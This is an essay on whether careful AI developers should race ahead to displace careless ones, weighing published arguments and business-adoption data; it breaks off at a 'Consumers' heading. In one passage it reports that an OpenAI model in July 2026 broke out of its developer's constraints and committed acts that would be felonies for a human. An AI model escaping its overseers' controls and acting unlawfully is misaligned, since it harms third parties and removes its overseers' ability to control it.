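# Accelerating AI to displace reckless developers: the argument, the objections and the evidence

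## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

The displacement argument is that a careful AI company reduces harm by advancing quickly enough to displace less careful ones. Most of its proponents accept that AI could do enormous damage. They reason that somebody will lead the field, so it should be a company that tests its systems properly and is willing to hold one back. Critics answer that rushing is itself dangerous, because it leaves less time for safety research and gives rivals a reason to rush too.

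The argument claims that a careful firm can win business from careless firms, and that total harm worldwide falls when it does. People often treat these as a single claim, but a company could take half its rivals' customers and still leave the world more dangerous if it did so by bringing hazardous systems into existence a year sooner.

### Developers, adopters and the frontier

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train AI models, and adopters use those models in their own products or operations. A hospital that uses a model to flag sick patients is an adopter. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as one that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" as one that uses a system under its own authority. A software company that builds a product on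 another company's model can count as a provider under the Act, but for the displacement argument it is an adopter, because it chooses whose model to buy. In the United States, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act would put duties such as incident reporting and outside review on companies that train the most capable models, and the lightest duties on companies that only use other people's tools.

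The capability frontier is the most that any existing AI system can do at a given time, and frontier developers are the few companies working at or near it. *SB 53* (2025), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Legislators need a definition they can measure, so the law that followed uses computing power. In the text at AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training.

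That number is already a poor guide. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing power than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that Anthropic's figure includes the later rounds of training, so it counts the same things as the Californian law. The European definition of "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, is more relevant here, because customers buy ability and a careless firm may get near the frontier with less computing power than legislators assumed.

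Acceleration means deliberately making AI reach a given level of capability sooner. In a forum post on the trade-offs involved, Hobbhahn and Räuker use the word more broadly to include anything that speeds up AI progress, even efficient training methods that safety researchers discover by accident.

### What careless deployment looks like

Careful firms publish documents about their practices, which makes careful practice easier to describe than careless practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers assess the risks of a new model before release to decide whether it needs extra safeguards, and in 2025 several of them added filters against harmful queries about weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further tests would find dangerous abilities, although its own tests had found no definitive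 evidence of them. A careless developer tests a model briefly, releases it without the filters and treats the lack of proof that it is dangerous as good enough.

Among adopters, carelessness usually means putting an unreliable system in charge of important work. The investor Evan J. Zimmerman collected older examples in VentureBeat's *Dumb AI is a bigger risk than strong AI*. Police relied on facial recognition software and arrested the wrong people. Hospitals across the United States predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a tool that was often wrong. He thinks such failures happen because engineers test a technique in fields where errors are tolerable, and organisations then use it in fields where they are not.

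Even firms that understand the risks may cut safety because rivals who cut it gain an advantage. This kind of competition is called a race to the bottom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company shortens its safety tests to release sooner, the others feel pressure to respond, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same. OpenAI acknowledged this danger in its Charter, where it worried about a race in the late stages of AI development "without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

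### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Other developers will build advanced AI whether or not the careful firm does.
2. Developers differ in how much care they take.
3. A careful firm that moves faster gains a lead, that is, a distance in capability or in months between it and the next developer.
4. The lead takes customers, talent and money from careless firms.
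5. Careless deployment therefore shrinks.
6. The harm avoided exceeds the harm that the extra speed adds.

Any one of these claims can be false even if the rest are true. The commercial claim is only that customers, talent and money will move away from reckless developers. The claims that follow it are about harm.

The argument depends on the claim that others would build advanced AI even if the careful firm held back. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports the writer Scott Alexander's worry that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones arrive first. Grace doubts that this is reason enough to dismiss slowing down. The relevant evidence is how other developers and governments behave, and some of that behaviour changed in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing the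 frontier, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. If the leading developers would slow down together, the claim that others will build advanced AI regardless is too strong. But voicing support is easy, and the better test is whether these companies slow down when they would lose something by doing so.

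Some advocates of racing hold that the other side's choice hardly matters. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs that reasoning for rival states. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) If neither state races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whether its rival races (2 rather than 0) or not (4 rather than 3), although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. The paper replies that a state can influence its rival's choice, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The same probably applies to firms.

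The phrase "whether or not" raises a further difficulty. If the arrival date of advanced AI is fixed, a careful firm adds no danger by moving fast, because it cannot bring the date forward. But a firm important enough to bring the date forward could presumably also delay it by holding off. The argument works best between these cases, when one firm's effort affects who leads much more than it affects when the technology arrives.

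The argument requires that some developers be more careful than others. Published safety frameworks, incident records and outside audits can help show whether they are, though a framework is direct evidence only of what a firm promises and indirect evidence of what it does. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. So developers differ at least in openness. Accident records would be a better measure of care, and older high-risk industries developed their safety practices in response to accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that relying on accidents may not work for AI, because some of the harms could be irreversible and firms have to prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet.

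Even if some firms are more careful than others, they may still not be careful enough. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that observers grade Anthropic on a curve and that even the less reckless companies plainly do not have the problem under control. In July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), an OpenAI model broke out of the constraints OpenAI had set and did things that would have been white-collar felonies for a human. One escape does not make OpenAI as careless as the worst developer, but it does show that a firm with a published safety framework can lose control of a system. Displacing a reckless developer achieves little if the firm that replaces it also loses control of its systems.

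A careful firm that speeds up gains a lead only if its rivals fail to keep pace. Rivals may copy its methods, hire its staff, or learn from its success that a capability is achievable. Hobbhahn and Räuker emphasise that a demonstration can speed up everyone else even when the firm shares its methods only with organisations it trusts. A firm that tests for longer also loses some of its lead at every release. The relevant evidence is how many months pass between one developer reaching a level of capability and the next developer reaching it.

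Even if the lead is real, it must draw business away from careless firms in particular. In Hobbhahn and Räuker's best case, aligned models (those whose goals fit the broader goals of humanity) perform better than any others and everyone adopts them. They find it plausible that most buyers care a lot about performance and little about safety, which is why a careful firm would need to be at the frontier. They also allow that alignment may reduce performance, in which case aligned models would never perform best. The leader's new customers may also be people who bought no AI before, or who left another careful firm. Total sales don't distinguish these cases, so the useful evidence is data on which firms customers left and which they joined.

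A firm that takes customers from careless firms may still not reduce careless deployment. If the market doubles, careless firms can have a smaller share of it and still deploy more than before. A developer that is falling behind may drop its remaining tests to catch up, or publish its model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. The relevant evidence for this premise is what firms release when they fall behind, how long they test it, and how often it goes wrong for their customers.

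Write *A* for the expected harm from careless deployment that the careful firm prevents, and *S* for the expected harm that its extra speed adds. The argument works only if *A* > *S*. Nobody can observe either quantity directly, and most of the evidence here comes from formal models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a single frontier where danger rises as models become more capable and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Whether delay reduces risk depends on which effect is larger. In a model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent under one form of pacing, which also reduces the services AI would provide over five years by 13 percent.

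I would not put much weight on the exact figures, since they depend on how productive safety research is, and nobody knows that.

The two results also compare a slow frontier with a fast one, which is different from one careful firm speeding up while the others carry on. On the other side, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to use as research assistants. If so, slowing down also slows safety work, and *S* is smaller than it appears.

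### The two forms of the argument

In another form of the argument, the careless party is an adopter rather than a developer, and the remedy is to replace its half-reliable system with a reliable one sooner. Zimmerman's essay, with its slogan "not less AI, smarter AI", is a clear example. The reasoning is that organisations already depend on poor systems and will not give them up, so the harm continues until something better arrives. The improvement can come from any developer, with no need to beat a reckless rival, provided that it is more reliable at the task in question and adopters switch to it.

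Both provisos are doubtful. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that most systems for predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment use decades-old statistical methods, mainly simple regression models. It says a major reason is safety, because complex models are harder to test for every condition they will meet. Where organisations avoid complex models for that reason, a more capable frontier model displaces very little. Less cautious organisations may instead be tempted to use it to automate work that people still do.

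A more capable system is not necessarily more reliable, either. Much of Zimmerman's remedy is better training for engineers, better data and models that outsiders can audit, and a firm could supply most of that without advancing the frontier of AI capability. He also warns that when many organisations build on one underlying model, a flaw in it affects all of them. Replacing a dozen mediocre systems with one good one reduces ordinary errors but raises the chance that everybody fails in the same way at once. He is right to compare AI with people, citing an error rate as high as 39 percent for human police line-ups, because the fair comparison for any system is with whatever the adopter would otherwise use.

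### Neighbouring positions

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that emerged online in 2022 and favours unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI. Its proponents value growth for its own sake, and some measure a civilisation's advance by the energy it uses. They generally consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible, so they have little reason to compare *A* and *S* or to care which firm goes faster. Advocates of displacement take the risk seriously and have reason to regret a careless firm speeding up.

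Differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, is a strategy of developing protective technologies sooner and harmful ones later. *Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* lists work that the strategy's supporters would speed up, such as alignment research, governance frameworks and security against cyberattacks and biological threats. The displacement argument is instead for speeding up general-purpose capability, which helps attackers as well as defenders, so any benefit from doing so depends on the character of the leading firm.

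*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* takes a less familiar view, recommending acceleration so that society adapts. Its main example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose open release made people take the problem of faked pictures more seriously, and it criticises OpenAI for keeping its strongest models closed. Someone who wants careful firms to displace careless ones would usually want the careful firms' models closed, so that those firms control who uses them and how.

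The race to the top, in which one firm's safety practices press its rivals to match them, is also a separate mechanism. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei explaining that it does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI, and replies that Anthropic is in practice running both races. In the race between nations that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise, a state races because losing would be bad for that state. The displacement argument is moral rather than self-interested, so its advocates have to show that the careful firm's victory is better for everyone else as well.

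## Who has argued for racing ahead in the name of safety?

People have cited the danger of careless developers to argue for different goals. Some want AI to advance as fast as possible. Others want their own side to be well ahead, which can also be achieved by slowing the rival down. The AI companies have often argued only for being among the leading developers. Each of the best-known advocates relies on only some of the six premises.

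### OpenAI and the promise to step aside

OpenAI began with the worry that the wrong company might build AI first. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote in the email, now in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI that might attract many of the top fifty or so researchers, with the technology belonging to the world. His case for being first depends on the premise that others will build AI anyway. It also depends on the belief that Google would be a worse winner, for which he offered no argument.

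OpenAI made a more careful version of the argument in its 2018 Charter. The company said it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affected society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It was also worried about a late-stage race, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, and a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

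OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival that was close to AGI fits the logic of displacement well. Overtaking a careful project prevents no careless deployment, and competing with it only speeds up development. OpenAI promised nothing about a careless project that was close to AGI, and presumably meant to keep competing with it. The promise's weakness was that OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough to help, and companies seldom think that well of their rivals.

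The clause still appears in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), but the main argument there for releasing models early is that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, which is unrelated to rivals. People and institutions can adjust to each system before a stronger one arrives. OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It also said that it might change its plans if an unsafe race was accelerating, and that developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

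By 2026 OpenAI no longer argued that one careful project should finish first. Altman (2026) left the promise to step aside out of *Our principles* and wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and other AGI efforts before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise, and quoted a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring. In November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They wanted many companies to succeed and rejected a race with a "sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. This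 position is hard to reconcile with displacing reckless developers, which works only if some companies lose.

### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's founding team included people who had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. They knew how quickly larger models improved, and they justified building more of them by the need for research. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a major reason the company exists is that safety research on frontier systems is necessary and requires an organisation that can work with large models while prioritising safety.

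The company argued that its safety research could not rely on smaller models. The problems that worried it most might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

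All of this requires staying close to the frontier, but not being first. Anthropic described the trade-off by saying that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Because of this trade-off, the company kept most of its capabilities research unpublished. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only once the public state of the art had come closer to it. A firm can therefore study a frontier model without selling it, at least for a while and at some cost in revenue.

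This case assumes that others will build advanced AI regardless and that some developers take more care than others, but not that customers will leave careless firms. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer progress to slow down, but that it had to prepare for what it expected, not what it hoped for.

Matuschak's notes on Anthropic, titled *Anthropic*, found the company's case for its approach unpersuasive. He objected that the case included no discussion of incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and no account of how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. The complaint about incentives is a little harsh, since Anthropic acknowledged the danger of accelerating deployment and planned to make public commitments about when it would build stronger models. But acknowledging the pressure does not explain how the company would resist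 it. Matuschak was right that the effect on other labs was missing, which was a large gap for a company that hoped to make the whole field safer.

### Karnofsky's careful lab

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that pushing AI forward too fast could lead to catastrophe, but going too slowly could let someone less cautious push ahead instead. He suggested that a "successful, careful AI lab" was one thing that could help.

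Karnofsky had in mind a company that is at least moderately competitive and much more concerned about alignment than its peers. It could make a lot of money and spend some of it on alignment research. Other labs could learn from its security and governance, because copying what works elsewhere is much easier than inventing it. People who worry about AI could gain experience there and later have influence at other companies or in government. He thought such a lab could avoid speeding up the field much, and still make big profits, if it never released anything more advanced than others already had.

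In its modest form, Karnofsky's argument only needs the lab to be at the frontier, without releasing products more capable than its rivals'. This restraint makes it harder to displace those rivals, because the lab has to win customers on price, reliability or trust. Karnofsky saw a much larger benefit if the lab gained a lead of several months, because it could then use early human-level AI systems to do alignment research and test for danger.

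He acknowledged that an AI lab can do almost unlimited harm, that outsiders have no sure way to tell whether its leaders deserve trust, and that until systems become truly dangerous there is nearly always an argument for moving fast now to stay relevant later. Every lab can also believe that it is the careful one. Some critics expected a lab that needed investors and talent to become a force against slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive publicly asked for a slower pace in 2026, which counts against that prediction, though he still opposes stopping.

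Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in the company. He argued in the interview that too many AI developers do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, and he rejected the common view that everyone in AI would like to slow down but nobody dares to do so alone. He said these developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to be at the frontier.

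He then considered what would happen if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He thought progress would slow slightly because fewer people would be working on capabilities. He would welcome the slower pace in itself, but expected the overall result to be bad. He thus concedes to critics that worried people who join AI companies make AI arrive sooner, and his case depends on that effect being small.

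The argument also depends on most rivals wanting to race. The support for pacing among rival chief executives in September 2026 suggests that some may not. But InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported that President Trump had rejected pacing because it would let China get ahead. Karnofsky's picture of rivals seems too bleak for the leading American companies, but perhaps about right for some of the governments behind them.

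### Winning against China

Andreessen and Aschenbrenner both argued for racing against another country. They share a rival but very little else.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published an essay on AI risk on the firm's website in June 2023. He dismissed four of the five risks he considered, including the risk that AI will kill people of its own accord. He accepted that criminals and hostile governments would misuse AI, but said the police, the army and others should use AI to defend against them. He wrote that the greatest risk was China achieving global dominance in AI, and that the West should therefore drive AI into its economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can". He concluded, "We win, they lose", as quoted in Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023).

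Andreessen does call for speed. He assumes that others will build AI whatever the West does, and says it will be everywhere, like air. But he distinguishes developers by the political system they live under, and hardly at all by how well they test their models. Since he thinks extra speed adds almost no danger, the benefit of displacing China does not have to be large to outweigh that danger.

By October, Andreessen's case for acceleration hardly relied on a rival. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he defined accelerationism as deliberately propelling technological development and held that any slowing of AI would cause deaths. He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology. His argument offers little support to people who want a careful firm to win, because he regards much of what makes a firm careful as part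 of the problem.

However, one of Andreessen's economic claims is a problem for the displacement argument. He argues that the owner of a new technology earns most by selling it to the largest possible market, so prices fall until everybody has it. If so, a careful developer that wins the race for commercial reasons will also end up selling to careless adopters, unless it refuses to sell to them.

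Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, takes the danger much more seriously. In *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He also expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate AI research and improve very quickly. During that period, developers might have to pause for, say, six months to make sure they could control what they were building.

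A developer can stop for six months and stay in front only if it is well ahead. With a two-year lead it would still be eighteen months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would fall four months behind. Aschenbrenner calls pausing in this way "cashing in" part of the lead, and he thinks that with only two months to spare the United States would almost certainly race on without stopping. He has little faith in treaties, because each side would be tempted to race ahead secretly, and he would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win.

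He wants a lead, and speed is only one way to get it. Much of what he recommends would hold China back or stop it from catching up. This includes export controls on chips and much tighter security at American labs, where he believed Chinese spies could easily steal the key methods. Better security widens the lead without making new capabilities arrive any sooner, so a person could accept his whole case for a two-year lead and still oppose accelerating.

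Two of Aschenbrenner's own claims are in tension with this argument. He says that a lead of mere months could be militarily decisive, which would give the leader a strong reason not to give up any of those months for safety. He also expects dramatic progress and soaring AI revenue to alert the Chinese government to what is at stake, so an American sprint may create the determined rival that was supposed to justify it.

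### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei has given the fullest account of how a careful company might make its rivals safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) began by arguing that the odds of an AI disaster depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a company which built AI carefully could reduce the risk from everyone's models, including its competitors'.

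He says this can happen in several ways. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract the best talent, which encourages rivals to adopt similar practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. These effects make up the race to the top, which he distinguishes from "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

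Amodei's argument assumes that careless rivals will stay in business and become safer by copying what Anthropic does. Unlike the displacement argument, it does not depend on those firms losing customers and shrinking.

His best example is recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in X, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and often implicit.

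The mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, he does not say which practices spread this way, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that applicants know Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, so they may mention a practice to get the job. Other companies could then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits. Publishing the method may also weaken it, since rivals now know that Amodei asks candidates to deliver the message.

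A more public test came in September 2026. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine safety from inside the company with access like an employee's. InfoCom reported that Altman then said OpenAI also intended to place third-party evaluators in its development teams. This looks like the race to the top, but Altman was only stating an intention, and OpenAI was reportedly also backing a bill that would require independent testing. Expected regulation may have influenced OpenAI as much as Anthropic's example did. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, suspected another motive. He warned that calls for stricter safety could help the leading labs preserve their position by letting them set everyone else's rules.

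Amodei argues that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can put more pressure on others to improve, but he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years and has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

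He judges the strategy by whether overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. That is a fair test of whether to found the company, but not of how fast it should go, because Anthropic could be lowering overall risk and still lower it further by moving more slowly.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic, by running both races, induces other companies to join both. Whether this lowers the overall risk depends on how safe the "top" is, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's version "woefully inadequate". Suppose, for illustration, that copying Anthropic's practices cuts every developer's chance of a disaster by a tenth, while the faster race raises it by a fifth. The risk is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times what it was, so the world is worse off even though every company has adopted better practices. If the practices cut the risk by nine tenths instead, the same race would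 be well worth running.

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's systems, except the economic and social ones, but doubts that competent operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Nobody can settle this yet. In 2023 Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable, and said it should act as though it might be in that scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not. If that scenario is real, better practices would achieve little and the extra speed would do all the harm Mowshowitz fears.

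### Does a careful firm have to lead?

Mowshowitz also takes up the footnote. If a company can race to the top from second place, or from a tie for first, it is not obvious why it should try to be ahead. Leading gives it only somewhat more influence, which it has to weigh against all the extra acceleration that comes with leading. Amodei does not estimate the gain in influence or the extra acceleration.

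Whether a company needs to lead probably depends on the kind of influence it wants. Safety techniques should spread about as well from second place, because a rival adopts a technique if it works and costs little, and Karnofsky treats low cost as essential. The inventor needs models comparable to the rival's for testing, but not better ones. New dangers are likely to appear first in the most capable models, so the leader is better placed to warn the world about them. Falling behind would most harm a company's ability to attract researchers and customers. Many researchers want to work at the frontier, and a company that loses customers to a better product can no longer use them to pressure anyone.

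The best argument for being first is that rivals cannot easily claim care is bad for business when the most successful company is also a careful one. If the careful company is in second place, they can make that claim, whether or not care is the reason it is second.

A company in second place can still accelerate AI development, because a competitor a few weeks behind gives the leader a strong reason to hurry. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blamed the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models, and such a split can drive a race whichever company is ahead. A careful firm that wanted to reduce this pressure would have to stay further behind, and would lose some influence and some of its value as a place for research. Anthropic's founding case rules out being far behind but does not specify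 how large a gap would be acceptable.

The race to the top is therefore a good reason to keep up with the leading developers but a much weaker reason to pull ahead of them. But a company that never has the most capable model will struggle to win customers from careless rivals with a better product, and it has no spare months for safety work. Anyone who wants the careful firm to have those advantages has to defend the lead itself, as Aschenbrenner does, and show either that it justifies the extra speed or that the firm can get it some other way.

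## Does a better product take business away from careless firms?

A careful firm with a better product will usually gain business, but only the business it takes from careless firms reduces careless deployment. The harm this prevents has to make up for the harm that the careful firm's own growth adds.

### How much business has to move

Suppose a careful firm gains new use *Q*, in any convenient unit such as hours or queries, and each unit causes expected harm *c*. A share *d* of the new use comes from a careless firm whose product causes expected harm *r* per unit. Economists call *d* the diversion ratio, and competition authorities estimate it when two rivals want to merge. The careful firm adds harm *Qc*, while the careless firm's loss of business removes harm *dQr*, so total harm changes by

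*Qc* − *dQr* = *Q*(*c* − *dr*).

Total harm falls only if *d*, the share of the careful firm's new business that comes from the careless firm, is greater than *c*/*r*, the careful product's harm per unit divided by the careless product's. If the careless product is five times as harmful per unit, the careful firm must take more than a fifth of its new business from the careless one. If it is twice as harmful, the share must be more than half. If the two products are equally harmful, even taking all the new business from the careless firm leaves total harm unchanged.

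Suppose, using invented numbers, that *Q* is 100, *c* is 1 and *r* is 5. If the careful firm takes 30 of its 100 units from the careless firm, it adds 100 of harm and removes 150, so harm falls by 50. If it takes only 15, it still adds 100 but removes 75, so harm rises by 25.

The calculation so far assumes that the careful firm's product is no more dangerous per unit of use than before. But the firm wins customers by making the product more capable, which means it can also do more damage when it fails or is misused. Suppose the improvement raises the harm per unit, *c*, from 1 to 1.5, and that existing customers, who account for 400 units of use, get the new model too. The 100 new units of use now add 150 to total harm, and the existing use adds another 400 × 0.5 = 200. Diverting 30 units from the careless rival still removes only 150, so harm rises by 200. To break even, the firm would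 have to take 70 of its 100 new units from the rival.

Most of the damage in this example comes from customers the firm already had, so the strategy is riskier for a market leader than for a small entrant. If the new model is instead safer, so that *c* falls to 0.8, the same diversion of 30 units cuts total harm by 150, and more than half of that reduction comes from the careful firm's own product getting safer.

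The formula treats harm as proportional to use, which fits bad advice or faked pictures better than a catastrophe that a single system could cause. For that kind of catastrophe, the effect of faster AI development matters more than market share.

### What keeps the ratio low

In a fast-growing market, much of a firm's new business comes from people new to the market rather than from rivals. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) gives figures from Apptopia, a firm that estimates how many people use mobile apps. The chatbot app market grew by 152 percent in the year to January 2026, while ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent. If both figures cover the same users, the number of people using ChatGPT still grew by about 65 percent. A careless firm could likewise lose market share to a better product and still gain users.

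Cheaper rivals also lower the ratio, because a customer who came for the best model may leave for one that is good enough. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that the average price of a million tokens, the pieces of text developers charge for, fell 21 percent in a single month in autumn 2026. A careless firm that has lost customers can also cut its price to attract new ones. The eventual fall in careless use, which is the measure that matters, may therefore be smaller than the number of customers who switched suggests.

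Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to displace than a company's service because they remain available even if the developer goes out of business. So far, American businesses have mostly used them alongside the leading models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* tracked the use of platforms that offer companies hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8 percent of businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform, up from 4.5 percent in January, and 96.4 percent of those platform users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. This is a rough proxy for open-weight use because it misses companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

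Careful firms refuse some kinds of work. They cannot take this demand from careless firms by building a better model, so *d* is zero for this work however capable the model becomes. This is a serious problem for the displacement argument, because careful firms refuse the uses they think most harmful, and those are the uses it would be most valuable to take from careless firms.

### Business customers

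The most useful business figures come from Ramp, an American company that handles corporate cards and invoices, because they record what firms pay for rather than what executives tell investors' surveys they use. But The Decoder points out that Ramp's index counts how many companies pay each AI provider, not how much they use or spend, and that Ramp's customers are mostly American.

| Businesses paying for | October 2025 | October 2026 |
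|---|---|---|
| Any AI | 44.8% | 56.8% |
| Anthropic | 14.3% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 35.8% | 40.6% |

The earlier figures are from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and the later ones are from Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by about 30 percentage points while the share paying for any AI rose by 12, so many of Anthropic's new customers must already have been paying another AI company. Yet OpenAI gained customers too. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI's figure jumps by about seven points between April and the summer of 2026, which may reflect a change in how Ramp counts.

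Ramp also tested whether businesses were switching from OpenAI to Anthropic. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, the monthly cancellation rate in January 2026 was about 4 percent at both companies. If businesses were switching, OpenAI's rate should have been higher. About 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and the share of all businesses that paid both had risen from 8 to 16 percent in a year. Kharazian concluded that companies were adding Anthropic as a second supplier.

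I think that is right about subscriptions, but it is weaker evidence about use. A company that moves most of its programming to Claude but keeps paying for a few ChatGPT accounts still counts as a customer of both. The gap between subscriptions and use could be large, because 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. If those few companies moved their work, the number of paying customers would hardly change.

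The figures for April 2026 look more like diversion. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic's share rose 3.8 points that month to 34.4 percent and OpenAI's fell 2.9 points to 32.3 percent, while the share of businesses paying for any AI rose only 0.2 points. Even so, OpenAI publishes a safety framework and tests its models before release. It may be less careful than Anthropic, but it is hard to believe that it causes five times as much harm per unit of use. If the difference is smaller, the diversion ratio would have to be much higher than a fifth for Anthropic's growth to reduce total harm.

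Better products evidently also win business for firms with poor safety records. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI, grew fastest in October 2026, from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of businesses. Earlier in the year it had been at the centre of the worst safety scandal of any leading chatbot. Kharazian credits its growth to a strong coding product, a popular agent and an enormous supply of computing power.

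### Consumers

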